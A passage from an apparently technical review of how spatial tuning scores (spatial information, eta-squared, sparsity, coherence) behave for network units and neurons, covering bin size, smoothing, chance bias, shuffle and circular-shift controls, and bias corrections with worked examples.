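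The units use tanh, so their activations can be negative, but the appendix that describes the scores gives no formula for lifetime sparseness and no rule for negative activations. It does state that a unit without spatial modulation scores 0, which fits the formula for $L$ given above. Under that formula, a unit whose raw activation is −0.5 in one half of the arena and 0.5 in the other would score slightly above 1, higher than a unit active in a single bin. Taking absolute values first would reduce the first unit's score to 0.

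Cueva and Wei describe grid-like responses as quite dense compared with a more localised code. A grid-like unit would therefore score lower on lifetime sparseness than a unit with a single small field, however regular its lattice.

### Shuffling the bins

Sparsity, spatial information and, as the previous section noted, eta-squared don't depend on where the bins are. Each is built from sums over bins, and a bin contributes only through its own occupancy, mean and variance. If the bins are equally visited, we can therefore rearrange a unit's means among them without changing any of these scores. For example, unit 4's means of 4, 0, 4 and 0 give 1 bit per activation, an eta-squared of 0.5 and a sparsity of 0.5. Rearranging them to 4, 4, 0 and 0 gives the same scores, although the map now has one wide field instead of two narrow ones.

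Cubero and colleagues also computed sparsity over head directions, in bins of 9 degrees. The usual score for direction treats each spike as an arrow pointing the way the animal faces and measures the length of the average arrow. It assumes a single preferred direction. If a neuron prefers two opposite directions equally, the arrows cancel and the score is near zero. Sparsity can work better here because it is the same whether the preferred directions are opposite or adjacent.

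Sparsity and spatial information cannot distinguish a place field from scattered active bins. In a room with 100 equally visited bins, a unit that is equally active in 10 adjacent bins and silent elsewhere has a sparsity of 0.1 and spatial information of 3.3 bits per activation. A unit with the same activation in 10 randomly placed bins gets the same scores.

### Coherence and the neighbouring bins

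Coherence is the only one of the four main scores that depends on how firing rates are arranged in the map. It goes back to Muller and Kubie's *The firing of hippocampal place cells predicts the future position* (1989). Earlier maps assigned each spike to the rat's position when the spike occurred. If a cell's firing instead predicts where the rat will be shortly afterwards, those maps misplace every spike slightly. A measure of how orderly a map is helps when comparing maps made with different time shifts.

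The calculation pairs each bin's mean activation with the average of its neighbours' means, then takes the correlation over all bins:

$$C = \operatorname{corr}_i\!\left(m_i,\; \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} m_j\right).$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of bins next to bin $i$, and $|N(i)|$ is the number of bins in that set. In a two-dimensional map, a bin away from the walls has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. In our row of four bins, the middle bins have two neighbours and the end bins have one.

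Unit 4 has means of 4, 0, 4 and 0 and neighbour averages of 0, 4, 0 and 4, so its coherence is −1. After the rearrangement to 4, 4, 0 and 0, the neighbour averages are 4, 2, 2 and 0, and the coherence is 0.71.

| Map | Bits per activation | Eta-squared | Sparsity | Coherence | Fisher $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1: 8, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.33 | −0.35 |
| Unit 2: 12, 10, 10, 10 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.993 | −0.33 | −0.35 |
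| Unit 3: 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.154 | 0.8 | 0.833 | 0.89 | 1.44 |
| Unit 3 rearranged: 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0.154 | 0.8 | 0.833 | −0.79 | −1.07 |
| Unit 4: 4, 0, 4, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −∞ |
| Unit 4 rearranged: 4, 4, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Units 1 and 2 have the same coherence because their maps have the same shape. Adding a constant to a map, or multiplying it by a nonzero constant, changes the neighbour averages in the same way, so the correlation stays the same. The constant can be negative, so unit 5 scores −0.33 even if the sign of its map is flipped. Coherence therefore requires no assumption about sign or baseline, but it is undefined for a flat map and doesn't measure how large the differences between bins are. It also weights every bin equally, however rarely the agent visits it.

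The last column applies the Fisher transform,

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+C}{1-C},$$

which stretches the scale near −1 and 1. Estimated correlations vary less from sample to sample when the true value is close to either end, and the transform makes the variation more even, which suits averages and significance tests. Some papers report $z$ under the name of coherence. A coherence above 1 must be a transformed value, but a value such as 0.5 could be either.

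*α-Calcium Calmodulin Kinase II Modulates the Temporal Structure of Hippocampal Bursting Patterns* reports transformed coherence values of 0.42 for mice with a mutation in an enzyme involved in learning and 0.52 for normal mice. These correspond to correlations of about 0.40 and 0.48. The mutant mice also had larger place fields, averaging 232 pixels compared with 162. Larger fields alone would raise coherence, so the mutants' lower value suggests that their maps were rougher from pixel to pixel.

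### Smoothing before scoring

Researchers often smooth a map before displaying it, replacing each bin's value with an average that includes the surrounding bins. Computing coherence from the smoothed map inflates the score because the averages for neighbouring bins share some of the original values. Smoothing unit 1 over each bin and its immediate neighbours changes 8, 0, 0, 0 to 4, 2.67, 0, 0 and raises its coherence from −0.33 to 0.88, close to the ramp's score.

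The effect is just as strong for pure noise. Suppose every bin of a large two-dimensional map has an independent random value, so the map's expected coherence is about zero. After smoothing with a moving average over 3 by 3 bins, bins that share a side have six of their nine original values in common, and bins that touch at a corner have four. This raises the expected coherence to about 0.81. *Proximal perimeter encoding in the rat rostral thalamus* smooths its maps this way but avoids the problem by computing coherence from an unsmoothed map.

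A subtler version of the same error is to correlate the raw map with a smoothed copy, which is how the study of ventral hippocampal neurons defines coherence. A bin's smoothed value usually includes its own raw value, so the two are correlated even in pure noise. With a 3 by 3 average, pure noise would score about 0.33. Leaving the central bin out of the average reduces the expected score for noise to about zero.

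### Why a ramp beats a compact field

Coherence is high when activation changes little from one bin to the next compared with how much it varies over the whole map. A ramp is ideal because the average of a bin's neighbours equals the bin's own value everywhere except at the walls. A compact field has an edge, where bins inside the field have silent neighbours and bins outside have active ones. Smaller fields have a larger share of their bins on the edge.

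In an arena of 20 by 20 bins without noise, a ramp from one wall to the opposite one has a coherence above 0.99. A level field of 3 by 3 bins away from the walls scores 0.80, and a field of a single bin scores about −0.01, no better than random noise. The 3 by 3 field scores about the same as the smoothed noise above, as expected, because smoothing turns each isolated value into a patch of that size. With smaller bins, the same field would cover more bins and have a higher coherence.

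The entorhinal study of ageing divides its virtual track into 2 cm bins and averages the firing rates of each bin's eight nearest neighbours, without smoothing the map first. It interprets a coherence of about 1 as perfectly spatial firing. If four of the neighbours are on each side, a noiseless field 10 cm wide with a uniform firing rate would score only about 0.75 on a 4-metre track. A gradual rise in firing from one end of the track to the other would score very close to 1.

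## How bin size and sample count shift the scores

All four scores are computed from an activation map, so they depend on the bin size and on how long the agent walks. For a walk of a given length, smaller bins show more detail but hold fewer samples each. To isolate the effect of bin size, we first assume that the agent walks forever, so that every bin mean is exact.

### Bin size with unlimited data

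The number of bins limits the score in bits. With $K$ equally visited bins, a nonnegative map can score at most $\log_2 K$ bits per activation, which it reaches when the unit is active in only one bin. A score of 3 bits is therefore close to the maximum for 10 bins but less than a third of the maximum for 1,000. Climer and Dombeck's track had 60 bins, which gives a maximum of 5.9 bits, and the curve they fitted to their measured scores levelled off at 5.8.

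Below the ceiling, splitting bins can raise spatial information and eta-squared but never lower them. Suppose we split a bin with occupancy $p$ and mean $m$ into two equally visited halves, with means $m+d$ and $m-d$. The between-bin variance rises by $p\,d^2$ and the total variance stays the same, so eta-squared rises unless $d$ is zero. Spatial information also rises, because it is the average of $x \log_2 x$ over the bins, with $x = m_i/\bar m$. This function curves upwards, so its average over the two halves is at least its value at their midpoint. Sparsity falls because the between-bin variance is in its denominator.

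Smaller bins raise the scores of Unit 3, the ramp, only slightly. If its activation rises steadily within each bin as well as between bins, splitting its four bins into eight raises eta-squared from 0.80 to 0.84 and bits per activation from 0.154 to 0.163. With infinitely many bins, the scores would reach only 0.85 and 0.166.

Bin size affects the scores differently when a field is smaller than a bin. For example, a noiseless unit might be active only in one 5 cm stretch of a 100 cm track.

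| Bins | Position of the field | Bits per activation | Eta-squared | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | Fills one bin | 4.32 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 cm | Inside one bin | 3.32 | 0.47 | 0.1 |
| 20 cm | Inside one bin | 2.32 | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| 20 cm | Half in each of two bins | 1.32 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

With 20 cm bins, the map spreads the activation over the whole bin, and variation inside the bin counts as noise. The last two rows differ only in where the grid lines fall. Shifting the grid by a few centimetres lowers this unit's spatial information by a full bit and cuts its eta-squared by more than half, so two units with identical fields in different places can get quite different scores.

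For a bell-shaped field on a track, the loss is approximately

$$\frac{b^2}{24 \ln 2\;\sigma^2} \approx 0.06\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)^2 \text{ bits},$$

where $b$ is the bin width and $\sigma$ is the field's standard deviation. Bins as wide as one standard deviation cost only 0.06 bits, and bins twice that wide cost about 0.2. Square bins in a room cost twice as much, because the blur acts in both directions. With unlimited data, there is thus little reason to use bins much narrower than the smallest field's standard deviation.

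The rule that finer bins never lower a score applies only when the new bins are made by dividing the old ones. A unit that is active in exactly half of a track scores 1 bit with two bins but 0.67 bits with three, because the middle bin mixes active and silent positions.

### The bins and smoothing that studies report

Network studies use very different grids.

| Study | Position bins for scoring | Ceiling in bits per activation |
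|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *Time Makes Space* | About 11 | 3.5 |
| *REMI* | 25 | 4.6 |
| Amil and colleagues | 900 | 9.8 |

The first row assumes that the 30 cm bins cover a room 100 cm on a side. All three ceilings assume equal occupancy. Even if all three studies used the same formula, their scores would not be comparable.

Smoothing changes the effective bin size. Amil and colleagues draw their maps on a grid of 60 by 60 bins but compute spatial information on one of 30 by 30. They smooth each map with a Gaussian filter, a bell-shaped weighted average, with a standard deviation of 3 bins. A unit active in a single bin away from the walls would then score only about 2.5 bits, far below the 30 by 30 grid's ceiling of 9.8 bits, so the filter affects the highest scores more than the grid does.

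Neuroscientists often use smaller bins and lighter smoothing. *INTENSE* (2026), which presents a method for finding what neurons respond to in calcium recordings, uses 4 cm squares for its place cell analysis. It smooths event counts and occupancy times with a standard deviation of one bin, then divides the counts by the times. Climer and Dombeck average over three 5 cm bins when they look for place fields.

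Smoothing lowers spatial information and eta-squared for the same reason larger bins do, but raises coherence, as the previous section explained. Researchers smooth anyway because real recordings are finite.

### What an untuned unit scores by chance

Suppose a unit's activations don't depend on position and are independent across steps. Its bin means will still differ by chance, which biases eta-squared upwards and also makes the unit look more selective on spatial information and sparsity.

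We can work out the expected eta-squared exactly by imagining that someone deals the recorded activations out to the time steps at random. The total variance $T$ stays the same whatever the deal. Bin $i$ receives $N_i$ of the $N$ activations, and the variance of its mean is

$$\frac{T}{N_i}\cdot\frac{N-N_i}{N-1}.$$

Weighting this by the occupancy $N_i/N$ and adding up the $K$ visited bins gives the expected between-bin variance, $T(K-1)/(N-1)$. Dividing by $T$ gives

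$$E[\eta^2] = \frac{K-1}{N-1}.$$

The result doesn't depend on the unit's mean, its variance or the shape of its noise, and it holds even if some bins are visited more than others. With 400 bins and 2,000 samples, the expected eta-squared is 399/1,999, or 0.20, the same as unit 1's score with its real field. The expected value is approximately one divided by the number of independent samples per bin. With one sample per bin, eta-squared is exactly 1 for any unit whose activation varies, because there is no variance within bins.

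Martorell's language-model recordings have 25 grid cells and 150 to 500 data points. Even if the moves were independent, the chance level of eta-squared over all cells would be 0.16 with 150 data points and 0.05 with 500.

The error is smaller for units with real tuning because less of their variance is noise that can be mistaken for tuning. With 400 bins and 2,000 samples, a true eta-squared of 0.5 becomes about 0.6, and 0.9 becomes about 0.92. The error compresses the scale to a range from 0.2 to 1 but doesn't change the expected order of the units.

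The score in bits behaves worse. For a nearly flat map, bits per activation are approximately the between-bin variance divided by $2 \ln 2\;\bar m^2$, so chance differences contribute about

$$E[I_{\text{act}}] \approx \frac{K-1}{2 \ln 2\; N}\cdot\frac{T}{\bar m^2}.$$

The last factor, the unit's variance divided by its squared mean, can vary widely between units. The table below compares four untuned units, again with 400 bins and 2,000 samples.

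| Untuned unit | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Expected eta-squared | Expected bits per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 10, standard deviation of 1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| Standard deviation equal to the mean | 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Active at one fixed level on 10% of steps | 3 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| Active at one fixed level on 1% of steps | 9.9 | 0.20 | 4.4 |

The approximation doesn't work for the last unit because its map is far from flat, but we can estimate its scores by counting active bins. The unit is active on about 20 steps, which nearly always fall in different bins, so about 20 of the 400 bins are active. Its spatial information is roughly $\log_2(400/20)$, or 4.3 bits, and slightly higher if two active steps share a bin. Its sparsity is about 0.05, as if it had a field that covered a twentieth of the room.

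A noiseless unit with a field covering a quarter of the same room scores 2 bits per activation and would rank below a unit whose activity is unrelated to position. This error is especially likely in networks trained to keep their activity sparse, because they contain many rarely active units.

This bias also affects scores for neurons in brains. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, by Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv, shows a neuron with significant place tuning and a high firing rate that scored lower than an untuned neuron with a low rate. Across all the place cells, the raw score showed no relation to peak firing rate. After the researchers corrected for the bias, the score rose steadily with peak rate, a real relation that the bias had hidden.

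### How much data is enough

Skaggs and colleagues judged twenty minutes adequate for a hippocampal neuron that fires about 0.5 times per second, which amounts to 600 spikes. Whether that is enough depends on the number of bins. If spikes arrive at random, the variance of the spike count equals its mean, and the formula above becomes

$$E[I_{\text{act}}] \approx \frac{K-1}{2 \ln 2 \times \text{number of spikes}}.$$

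With 600 spikes, an untuned neuron would score about 0.12 bits on a 100-bin grid and 0.48 bits on a 400-bin grid. Skaggs and colleagues made their maps with an adaptive binning method designed to minimise error, so a fixed number of bins only roughly describes their analysis.

Climer and Dombeck measured the error in simulations where they knew the true information. For bits per second computed from spikes, the average error exceeded 10% when the recording was shorter than 6 minutes, when the neuron fired less than 0.6 times per second, or when the session had fewer than 11 laps. Their simulated sessions lasted about 30 minutes on average, so 0.6 spikes per second is about 1,100 spikes, or 18 in each of the 60 bins. These limits would presumably be stricter with more bins. The lap limit is the easiest of the three to apply to a network, because 11 laps means the agent passed through each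 bin at least 11 times.

*Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory* (2021) comes close to that limit. It mapped the 50 recurrent units of a simulated robot's control network, using 15 trials in a maze of 110 bins. The maps looked noisy and none seemed to contain place information, although all 50 units together identified the robot's exact bin in 58% of cases. If each trial contributes about one independent visit per bin, an untuned unit would have an eta-squared of about 0.07. Real tuning of that strength would be hard to see in a map, so the noisy maps are stronger evidence against strong place units than against weak ones.

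### Correcting the bias

Epsilon-squared and omega-squared, described earlier, already remove the chance level from eta-squared. For information scores, one option is to calculate the expected bias with a formula and subtract it. *Hippocampal Representation of Touch-Guided Behavior in Rats* does this for the mutual information between spike counts and trial conditions. According to the paper, the formula requires at least two to four times as many trials as conditions. The study had two conditions and at least 12 trials, so it easily met this requirement. By the same rule, a map with 400 bins would need at least 800 to 1,600 independent samples. Even with 1,600, an untuned unit would have an eta-squared of 0.25, so scores still need correcting when there are enough samples for the formula to work.

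Another common method is to shuffle the data and subtract the average shuffled score. *Millisecond-Scale Motor Encoding in a Cortical Vocal Area* does this with 1,000 random reassignments of spike trains, then sets negative results to zero. For an untuned neuron, the corrected score should be negative about half the time, so setting negative scores to zero makes the average positive again. This doesn't matter when a study only reports which neurons pass a significance test, but it would bias an average over all units upward.

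A more serious flaw of simple subtraction is that it removes too much from neurons with small fields. In bins where a neuron never fires, the estimated rate is always exactly zero, so these bins add no error. The bias in a tuned neuron's score therefore depends on the number of bins in which it can fire, but shuffling spreads its spikes over all the bins and so overestimates the bias.

A neuron that fires evenly in 5 of 20 equally visited bins has a true score of 2 bits per spike. With 50 spikes, the formula gives a bias of $4/(2 \ln 2 \times 50)$, or 0.06 bits, so we would measure about 2.06 bits. The shuffled data have a bias of $19/(2 \ln 2 \times 50)$, or 0.27 bits. Subtracting this leaves 1.79 bits, which is further from the true score than the uncorrected measurement.

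Sheintuch and colleagues propose scaled shuffle reduction to fix this. They assume that the ratio between a neuron's own bias and its shuffled bias is the same for any length of recording, and estimate it by comparing a short part of the recording, of duration $t_1$, with the full duration $t_2$:

$$\hat I = I(t_2) - I_{\text{sh}}(t_2)\,\frac{I(t_1) - I(t_2)}{I_{\text{sh}}(t_1) - I_{\text{sh}}(t_2)}.$$

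Here $I$ is the measured score and $I_{\text{sh}}$ is the average shuffled score. For the neuron above, using half of the recording leaves 25 spikes and doubles both biases. From the half to the full recording, the measured score falls from 2.115 to 2.058 bits and the shuffled score falls from 0.548 to 0.274 bits. The first drop is 0.21 times the second. Subtracting 0.21 times 0.274 from 2.058 gives the true score of 2 bits.

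Two other methods correct the score without shuffling. They compute it from parts of the recording of different lengths $t$, fit a curve to the results, and use the curve's limit for an infinitely long recording, $a$, as the corrected score. The older method fits $a + b/t + c/t^2$, which goes to infinity as $t$ approaches zero, although a real score cannot. Sheintuch and colleagues replace it with a bounded curve, $a + b/(1+ct)$.

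The first test of the methods used simulated place cells with known information, based on the recorded movements of nine mice on a track. The second used 947 real place cells tracked over six 20-minute sessions. The sessions were joined into a single two-hour recording, and its score was treated as the true value. The methods were then used to estimate that score from 20 minutes of data.

| Method | Average error, simulated (bits per spike) | Average error, real (bits per spike) |
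|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.26 | – |
| Subtract the shuffled score | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Scaled shuffle reduction | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Unbounded curve | +0.18 | +0.09 |
| Bounded curve | −0.05 | −0.04 |

The two new methods clearly did best, and they agreed closely with each other. But the errors for single simulated neurons had a standard deviation of about 0.27 bits. That is no larger than the difference between two simulated recordings of the same neuron, so bias correction corrects the average score but doesn't reduce the random error in each one. The test on real neurons also assumes that the place fields stayed the same over the six sessions. If they moved, the two-hour map would be blurred and its score would be too low.

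A bias correction shows how much information smaller bins really add. As Sheintuch and colleagues shrank the bins, the uncorrected and shuffled scores kept rising, but the corrected scores levelled off above about 32 bins, each roughly 2.5 cm wide. For bins between 2 and 13 cm, the corrected score changed linearly with bin size, and they extended the line to a bin size of zero. This gave 1.78 bits per spike with one correction method and 1.76 with the other, compared with 1.90 without correction. Bins of 4 cm gave about 90% of the extrapolated value, and bins of 2 cm gave more than 95%.

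The straight line is a little surprising, because a smooth field should lose information in proportion to the square of the bin size. If the curve flattens for very small bins, the extended line slightly overestimates the true value. In longer recordings the line stayed straight down to smaller bins, so any error is probably small.

### Why successive steps are not independent

The chance levels above assume independent samples, but consecutive steps of a walk are nearly identical. In *Time Makes Space*, for example, the agent moves only a quarter of a centimetre in each 50-millisecond step, and each unit keeps 90% of its internal state from one step to the next. This similarity between steps is also a problem for cross-validation.

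The chance level rises only if both the activation and the position change slowly. Suppose an untuned unit's activation stays high for a second. If the agent spends that second in one bin, the whole episode counts towards that bin's mean, much as a single lucky sample would. If the agent jumped to a random place at every step, the episode would spread over many bins and do little damage. The chance level is larger than for independent samples by a factor of approximately

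$$1 + 2\sum_{k\ge 1} \rho(k)\,s(k),$$

where $\rho(k)$ is the correlation between activations $k$ steps apart and $s(k)$ is the probability that the agent is still in the same bin $k$ steps later.

If an untuned unit's activations have a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, and the agent takes 40 steps to cross a 10 cm bin, the unit's chance eta-squared is about 15 times the value given by the formula for independent samples. For a 20-minute recording with 24,000 steps and 100 bins, the formula gives 0.004, while the true chance level is about 0.06. Recurrent connections can keep a unit's activations correlated for much longer than its own decay would, which raises the chance level further.

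Slow activations can also give an untuned unit's map smooth patches that look like fields, because a high activation carries over into the next bins on the agent's path. This carry-over raises the unit's coherence well above zero.

### How the circular-shift control works

A circular shift gives a chance level that takes all of this into account. The researcher shifts the series of activations in time relative to the series of positions, for instance by 200 seconds, and moves the activations that run off the end back to the beginning. This breaks the match between activation and position but preserves the unit's mean, variance and slow fluctuations, as well as the agent's path. Recomputing the score for many shifts shows how high this unit would score, with this path, if its activation had nothing to do with position.

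Shuffling individual time steps would also break the match, but it would destroy the slow fluctuations too, making the chance level too low and letting too many units pass. Sheintuch and colleagues found more place cells with random shuffles than with circular shifts. They used circular shifts to test for significance and random shuffles to estimate the bias. For network units with long memories, circular shifts are probably better for both purposes.

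Skaggs and colleagues used this control in 1992. They shifted each spike train 100 times and called a neuron's spatial dependence significant if its score was more than 2.29 standard deviations above the average shifted score. In an eight-arm maze, 35% of neurons passed with the lights on and 20% in the dark. Average information per second fell by only 15%, from 0.326 to 0.278 bits. A change can look much bigger or smaller in the number of neurons above a threshold than in the average score, so it helps to report both.

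Computers now make 1,000 shifts routine. Sheintuch and colleagues used that many and accepted neurons that scored higher than 95% of their own shifted versions. This ranking requires no assumption about the shape of the chance distribution. If $r$ of $S$ shifted scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value (the probability of such a high score by chance) is $(r+1)/(S+1)$. With 100 shifts, the p-value can't fall below about 0.01, so researchers who test hundreds of units need more shifts.

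The time-shift control can fail if the shifts are much shorter than the unit's memory, because the activations stay nearly aligned with the positions. A repetitive path is a bigger problem. If an agent runs round a circular track at constant speed, shifting the activations by three seconds moves the field three seconds further along the track and leaves the score unchanged. Even a perfect place unit would not stand out from its shifted versions. Trained agents that follow habitual routes come close to this situation. One solution is to shift each lap by a different random amount, so that the fields no longer line up from lap to lap.

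For recordings made of many short walks, such as the five-second walks in *REMI*, a shift would mostly join pieces of unrelated walks. It is simpler to pair each walk's activations with another walk's positions.

### What a z-score mixes together

Many researchers report the result of this control as a z-score, which is the real score minus the average shuffled or shifted score, divided by the standard deviation of those shuffled or shifted scores. *INTENSE* counts a neuron as a place cell if the z-score of its spatial information exceeds 3, and 8,246 of 30,105 single-neuron recordings met this threshold. An earlier analysis of the same data required a z-score above 4. *INTENSE* lowered the threshold because a z-score above 3 has a probability of 0.0013 in a normal distribution, which is close to the threshold of its other tests.

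Chance scores are not quite normally distributed, because they cannot fall below zero and have a longer upper tail. With 100 bins and independent samples, an untuned unit has about a 0.35% chance of exceeding a z-score of 3, which is still much lower than the 27% of recordings that passed.

A z-score is better suited to deciding whether a unit depends on position at all than to measuring how strongly. The standard deviation of the chance scores shrinks as the recording grows, while the effect of position stays the same. With 100 bins, a unit with a true eta-squared of 0.05 has an expected z-score of about 3.4 after 1,000 independent samples and 35 after 10,000. A unit with a true eta-squared of 0.5 reaches about 34 after 1,000 samples, so we could not distinguish it from the weaker unit with the longer recording by z-score alone.

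Recording all units over the same steps removes part of this problem, and z-scores then make different measures rank the units more similarly. But units with longer memories still have fewer independent samples. For neurons, Sheintuch and colleagues found that the z-score of bits per spike rises with the firing rate, even though bits per spike is meant to measure only how specific the firing is. They recommend comparing neurons only after randomly discarding data until all have the same recording length and average rate. A corrected score with a p-value is usually easier to interpret than a z-score because it separates the strength of the tuning from the evidence for it.

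### Split-half checks

Another approach is to split the recording into two halves, compute a map from each, and correlate the two maps across bins. If the halves are independent, the expected correlation for an untuned unit is zero, regardless of the number of bins. Chance can produce a patch of high activation in one map, but that doesn't make high activation in the same place in the other map any more likely.

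For a tuned unit, the expected correlation is approximately

$$r \approx \frac{B}{B + W/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of independent samples per bin in each half. With one sample per bin, this is simply eta-squared. With 100 samples per bin, a unit with an eta-squared of only 0.05 reaches 0.84. A high correlation therefore means that the researcher has measured the map well, and like a z-score it says little about how selective the unit is.

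The two halves can also provide an unbiased estimate of the between-bin variance. Instead of squaring each bin's deviation from the overall mean, we multiply the deviation in one half by the deviation in the other:

$$\hat B = \sum_i p_i\,(m_i^{(1)} - \bar m^{(1)})(m_i^{(2)} - \bar m^{(2)}).$$

Squaring makes every error positive, so the errors add up. The errors in two independent halves are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, and their product averages zero. Dividing $\hat B$ by the total variance gives a version of eta-squared that is close to zero on average for an untuned unit.

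Both uses require independent halves, so each trajectory should go entirely into one half, as in cross-validation. Kanitscheider and Fiete mapped their units on two different sets of trajectories and illustrate the agreement with paired maps of four typical units. Correlating the two maps of each of the 256 units would show whether the maps of less typical units are equally repeatable.

### Sampling a frozen network

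For a network with frozen weights, the simplest way to reduce the bias is to collect more data. *REMI* records 102,400 separate walks and scores the units over 25 bins. Even if we count each walk as one independent sample, the chance level of eta-squared is only 0.0002. Wang and colleagues report that their maps did not depend on the duration or number of test runs, which suggests they had recorded enough. Anyone can repeat this check by doubling the recording and seeing whether the scores change.

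In *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied units that respond to particular moments in a waiting period, so their bins are times instead of places. They classified the units over 5,000 episodes and found that 21.0% were active around a specific moment and 61.8% rose or fell steadily. With that many episodes, chance differences between bins should be tiny. But long recordings cannot show that training created the pattern, and similar sequences appeared in the network before training.

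Bringing the chance level of eta-squared down to 0.01 takes about 100 independent samples per bin. For bits per activation, the number of samples needed depends on the unit. Getting the chance level below 0.05 bits takes about 14 samples per bin for a unit whose standard deviation equals its mean, and about 1,400 for a unit that is active on 1% of steps.

Smoothing reduces these numbers. Amil and colleagues drew 10,000 images from random positions, which gives about 11 independent samples per bin if their 900 bins cover only the area they sampled. Their smoothing filter cuts the error variance of each bin by a factor of about 113. Even an untuned unit that is active on 1% of images would then score less than 0.06 bits, so chance explains very little of the gap they found between sparse and dense networks. Smoothing also makes the maximum possible score much lower, as described earlier.

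A simulated agent can also start anywhere, so the researcher can sample every bin equally often. If the network has memory, the agent must move for long enough before each sample that the effects of the artificial start fade, and it should approach each bin from many directions. Sampling evenly makes the bin means equally reliable, but it also changes the occupancies in the formulas. The scores then describe a unit's activity in an evenly explored room, which can differ from its activity when the trained agent follows its usual routes.

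## Why the scores rank units differently

The table below lists the scores of the five example units and adds two columns. One is the mutual information between a single activation and the agent's bin. The other is how often the best possible guess of the bin from a single activation is right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. For units 2 to 5, both new columns assume bell-shaped noise with the same variance in every bin.

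| Unit | Bits per activation | Bits per step | Eta-squared | Sparsity | Coherence | Mutual information (bits) | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.33 | 0.13 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.993 | −0.33 | 0.81 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.384 | 0.8 | 0.833 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 72% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.49 | 42% |
| 5 | undefined | undefined | 0.75 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.74 | 49% |

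Bits per activation ranks the first four units 1, 4, 3, 2, and eta-squared ranks them in the reverse order, 2, 3, 4, 1. Sparsity, where a low value means selective, gives the same ranking as bits per activation. Bits per step does too, but only because of these units' particular scales. Coherence ranks the ramp first and unit 4 last, with units 1 and 2 tied.

Mutual information ranks the units in almost the same order as eta-squared but puts unit 3 above unit 2. Unit 3 has a different mean in every bin, while unit 2's activity only distinguishes bin 1 from the other bins.

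### Baseline and unreliability

For a nearly flat map, bits per activation are approximately $B/(2 \ln 2\;\bar m^2)$, and eta-squared is $B/T$. Both have the between-bin variance $B$ on top, so a larger difference between bins raises both scores. But one divides by the squared mean and the other by the total variance. Combining the two expressions gives

$$I_{\text{act}} \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2 \ln 2}\cdot\frac{T}{\bar m^2}.$$

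The last factor, total variance over squared mean, is 15 for unit 1, 2 for unit 4, 0.25 for unit 3 and 0.0076 for unit 2. The largest value is almost 2,000 times the smallest, while eta-squared ranges only from 0.2 to 0.9. The approximation is rough for units 1 and 4, but this factor differs so much between units that it still determines their order.

A high baseline lowers bits per activation by raising the mean. Unreliability raises the total variance but lowers eta-squared by the same factor, so bits per activation stay the same. Changing one property of unit 4 at a time shows which scores that property affects.

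| Change to unit 4 | Bits per activation | Bits per step | Eta-squared | Sparsity | Coherence | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.49 |
| Add 10 to every activation | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.97 | −1 | 0.49 |
| Quadruple the within-bin variance | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.16 |
| Multiply every activation by 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.49 |
| Swap bins 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

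Scale affects only bits per step, and spatial arrangement affects only coherence. For example, scaling unit 4's activity up by a factor of 10 raises its bits per step from half of unit 1's to five times unit 1's.

Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast between baseline and unreliability in simulated neurons. Bits per spike fell steadily as they raised the baseline from 0.5 to 5 spikes per second. When they added noise instead, F dropped sharply and bits per spike declined only gradually. Shifting the field by up to five bins from trial to trial also lowered F much more than bits per spike.

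Silencing the field on up to 90% of trials lowered F steeply but hardly changed bits per spike. For a field without a baseline, the formula for bits per spike gives the same value after silencing, because silencing the field on half the trials, for example, halves every bin mean and leaves the shape of the map unchanged. With a substantial baseline, the average field would shrink relative to the background, and bits per spike would also fall.

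### Full mutual information as a rival score

The Skaggs formula approximates mutual information under assumptions that network units rarely meet. Researchers can instead estimate mutual information itself. They divide the activations into levels, count how often each level occurs in each bin, and compute

$$I = \sum_i \sum_a P(i,a)\,\log_2 \frac{P(i,a)}{p_i\,P(a)},$$

where $P(i,a)$ is the share of steps on which the agent is in bin $i$ and the activation is at level $a$, and $P(a)$ is the share of all steps at that level.

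Unlike bits per step, this score cannot exceed the information needed to identify the bin, which is 2 bits for four equally visited bins. Flipping the sign of a unit's activity, rescaling it or shifting its baseline only relabels the levels, so the score stays the same. The score can also detect a dependence on position that leaves all the bin means equal, which eta-squared misses.

Unit 1 is active only in bin 1, so each activation gives 2 bits of information about the agent's position. But the unit is active on only one step in 16, so its activations contribute 2/16, or 0.125 bits, to the average step. When the unit is silent, the agent is slightly less likely to be in bin 1, which adds another 0.01 bits on average. The total is the mutual information of 0.13 bits in the table. It is much lower than the 2 bits per activation because it accounts for how rarely the unit is active.

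The main difficulty is choosing the levels. In a network with continuous activations, almost every recorded value is unique. If each value gets its own level, each level occurs in only one bin, and every unit's activation appears to determine the agent's position perfectly. With too few levels, real differences between bins disappear. The estimate also has a sampling bias, which grows with the number of levels.

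### When two scores have to agree

Some pairs of scores must rank units in the same or nearly the same order if the units meet certain conditions. The table applies when activations are nonnegative, all units share the same recording, and there is enough data to ignore sampling error.

| Pair of scores | Condition for the same order |
|---|---|
| Bits per activation and bits per step | All units have the same mean activation |
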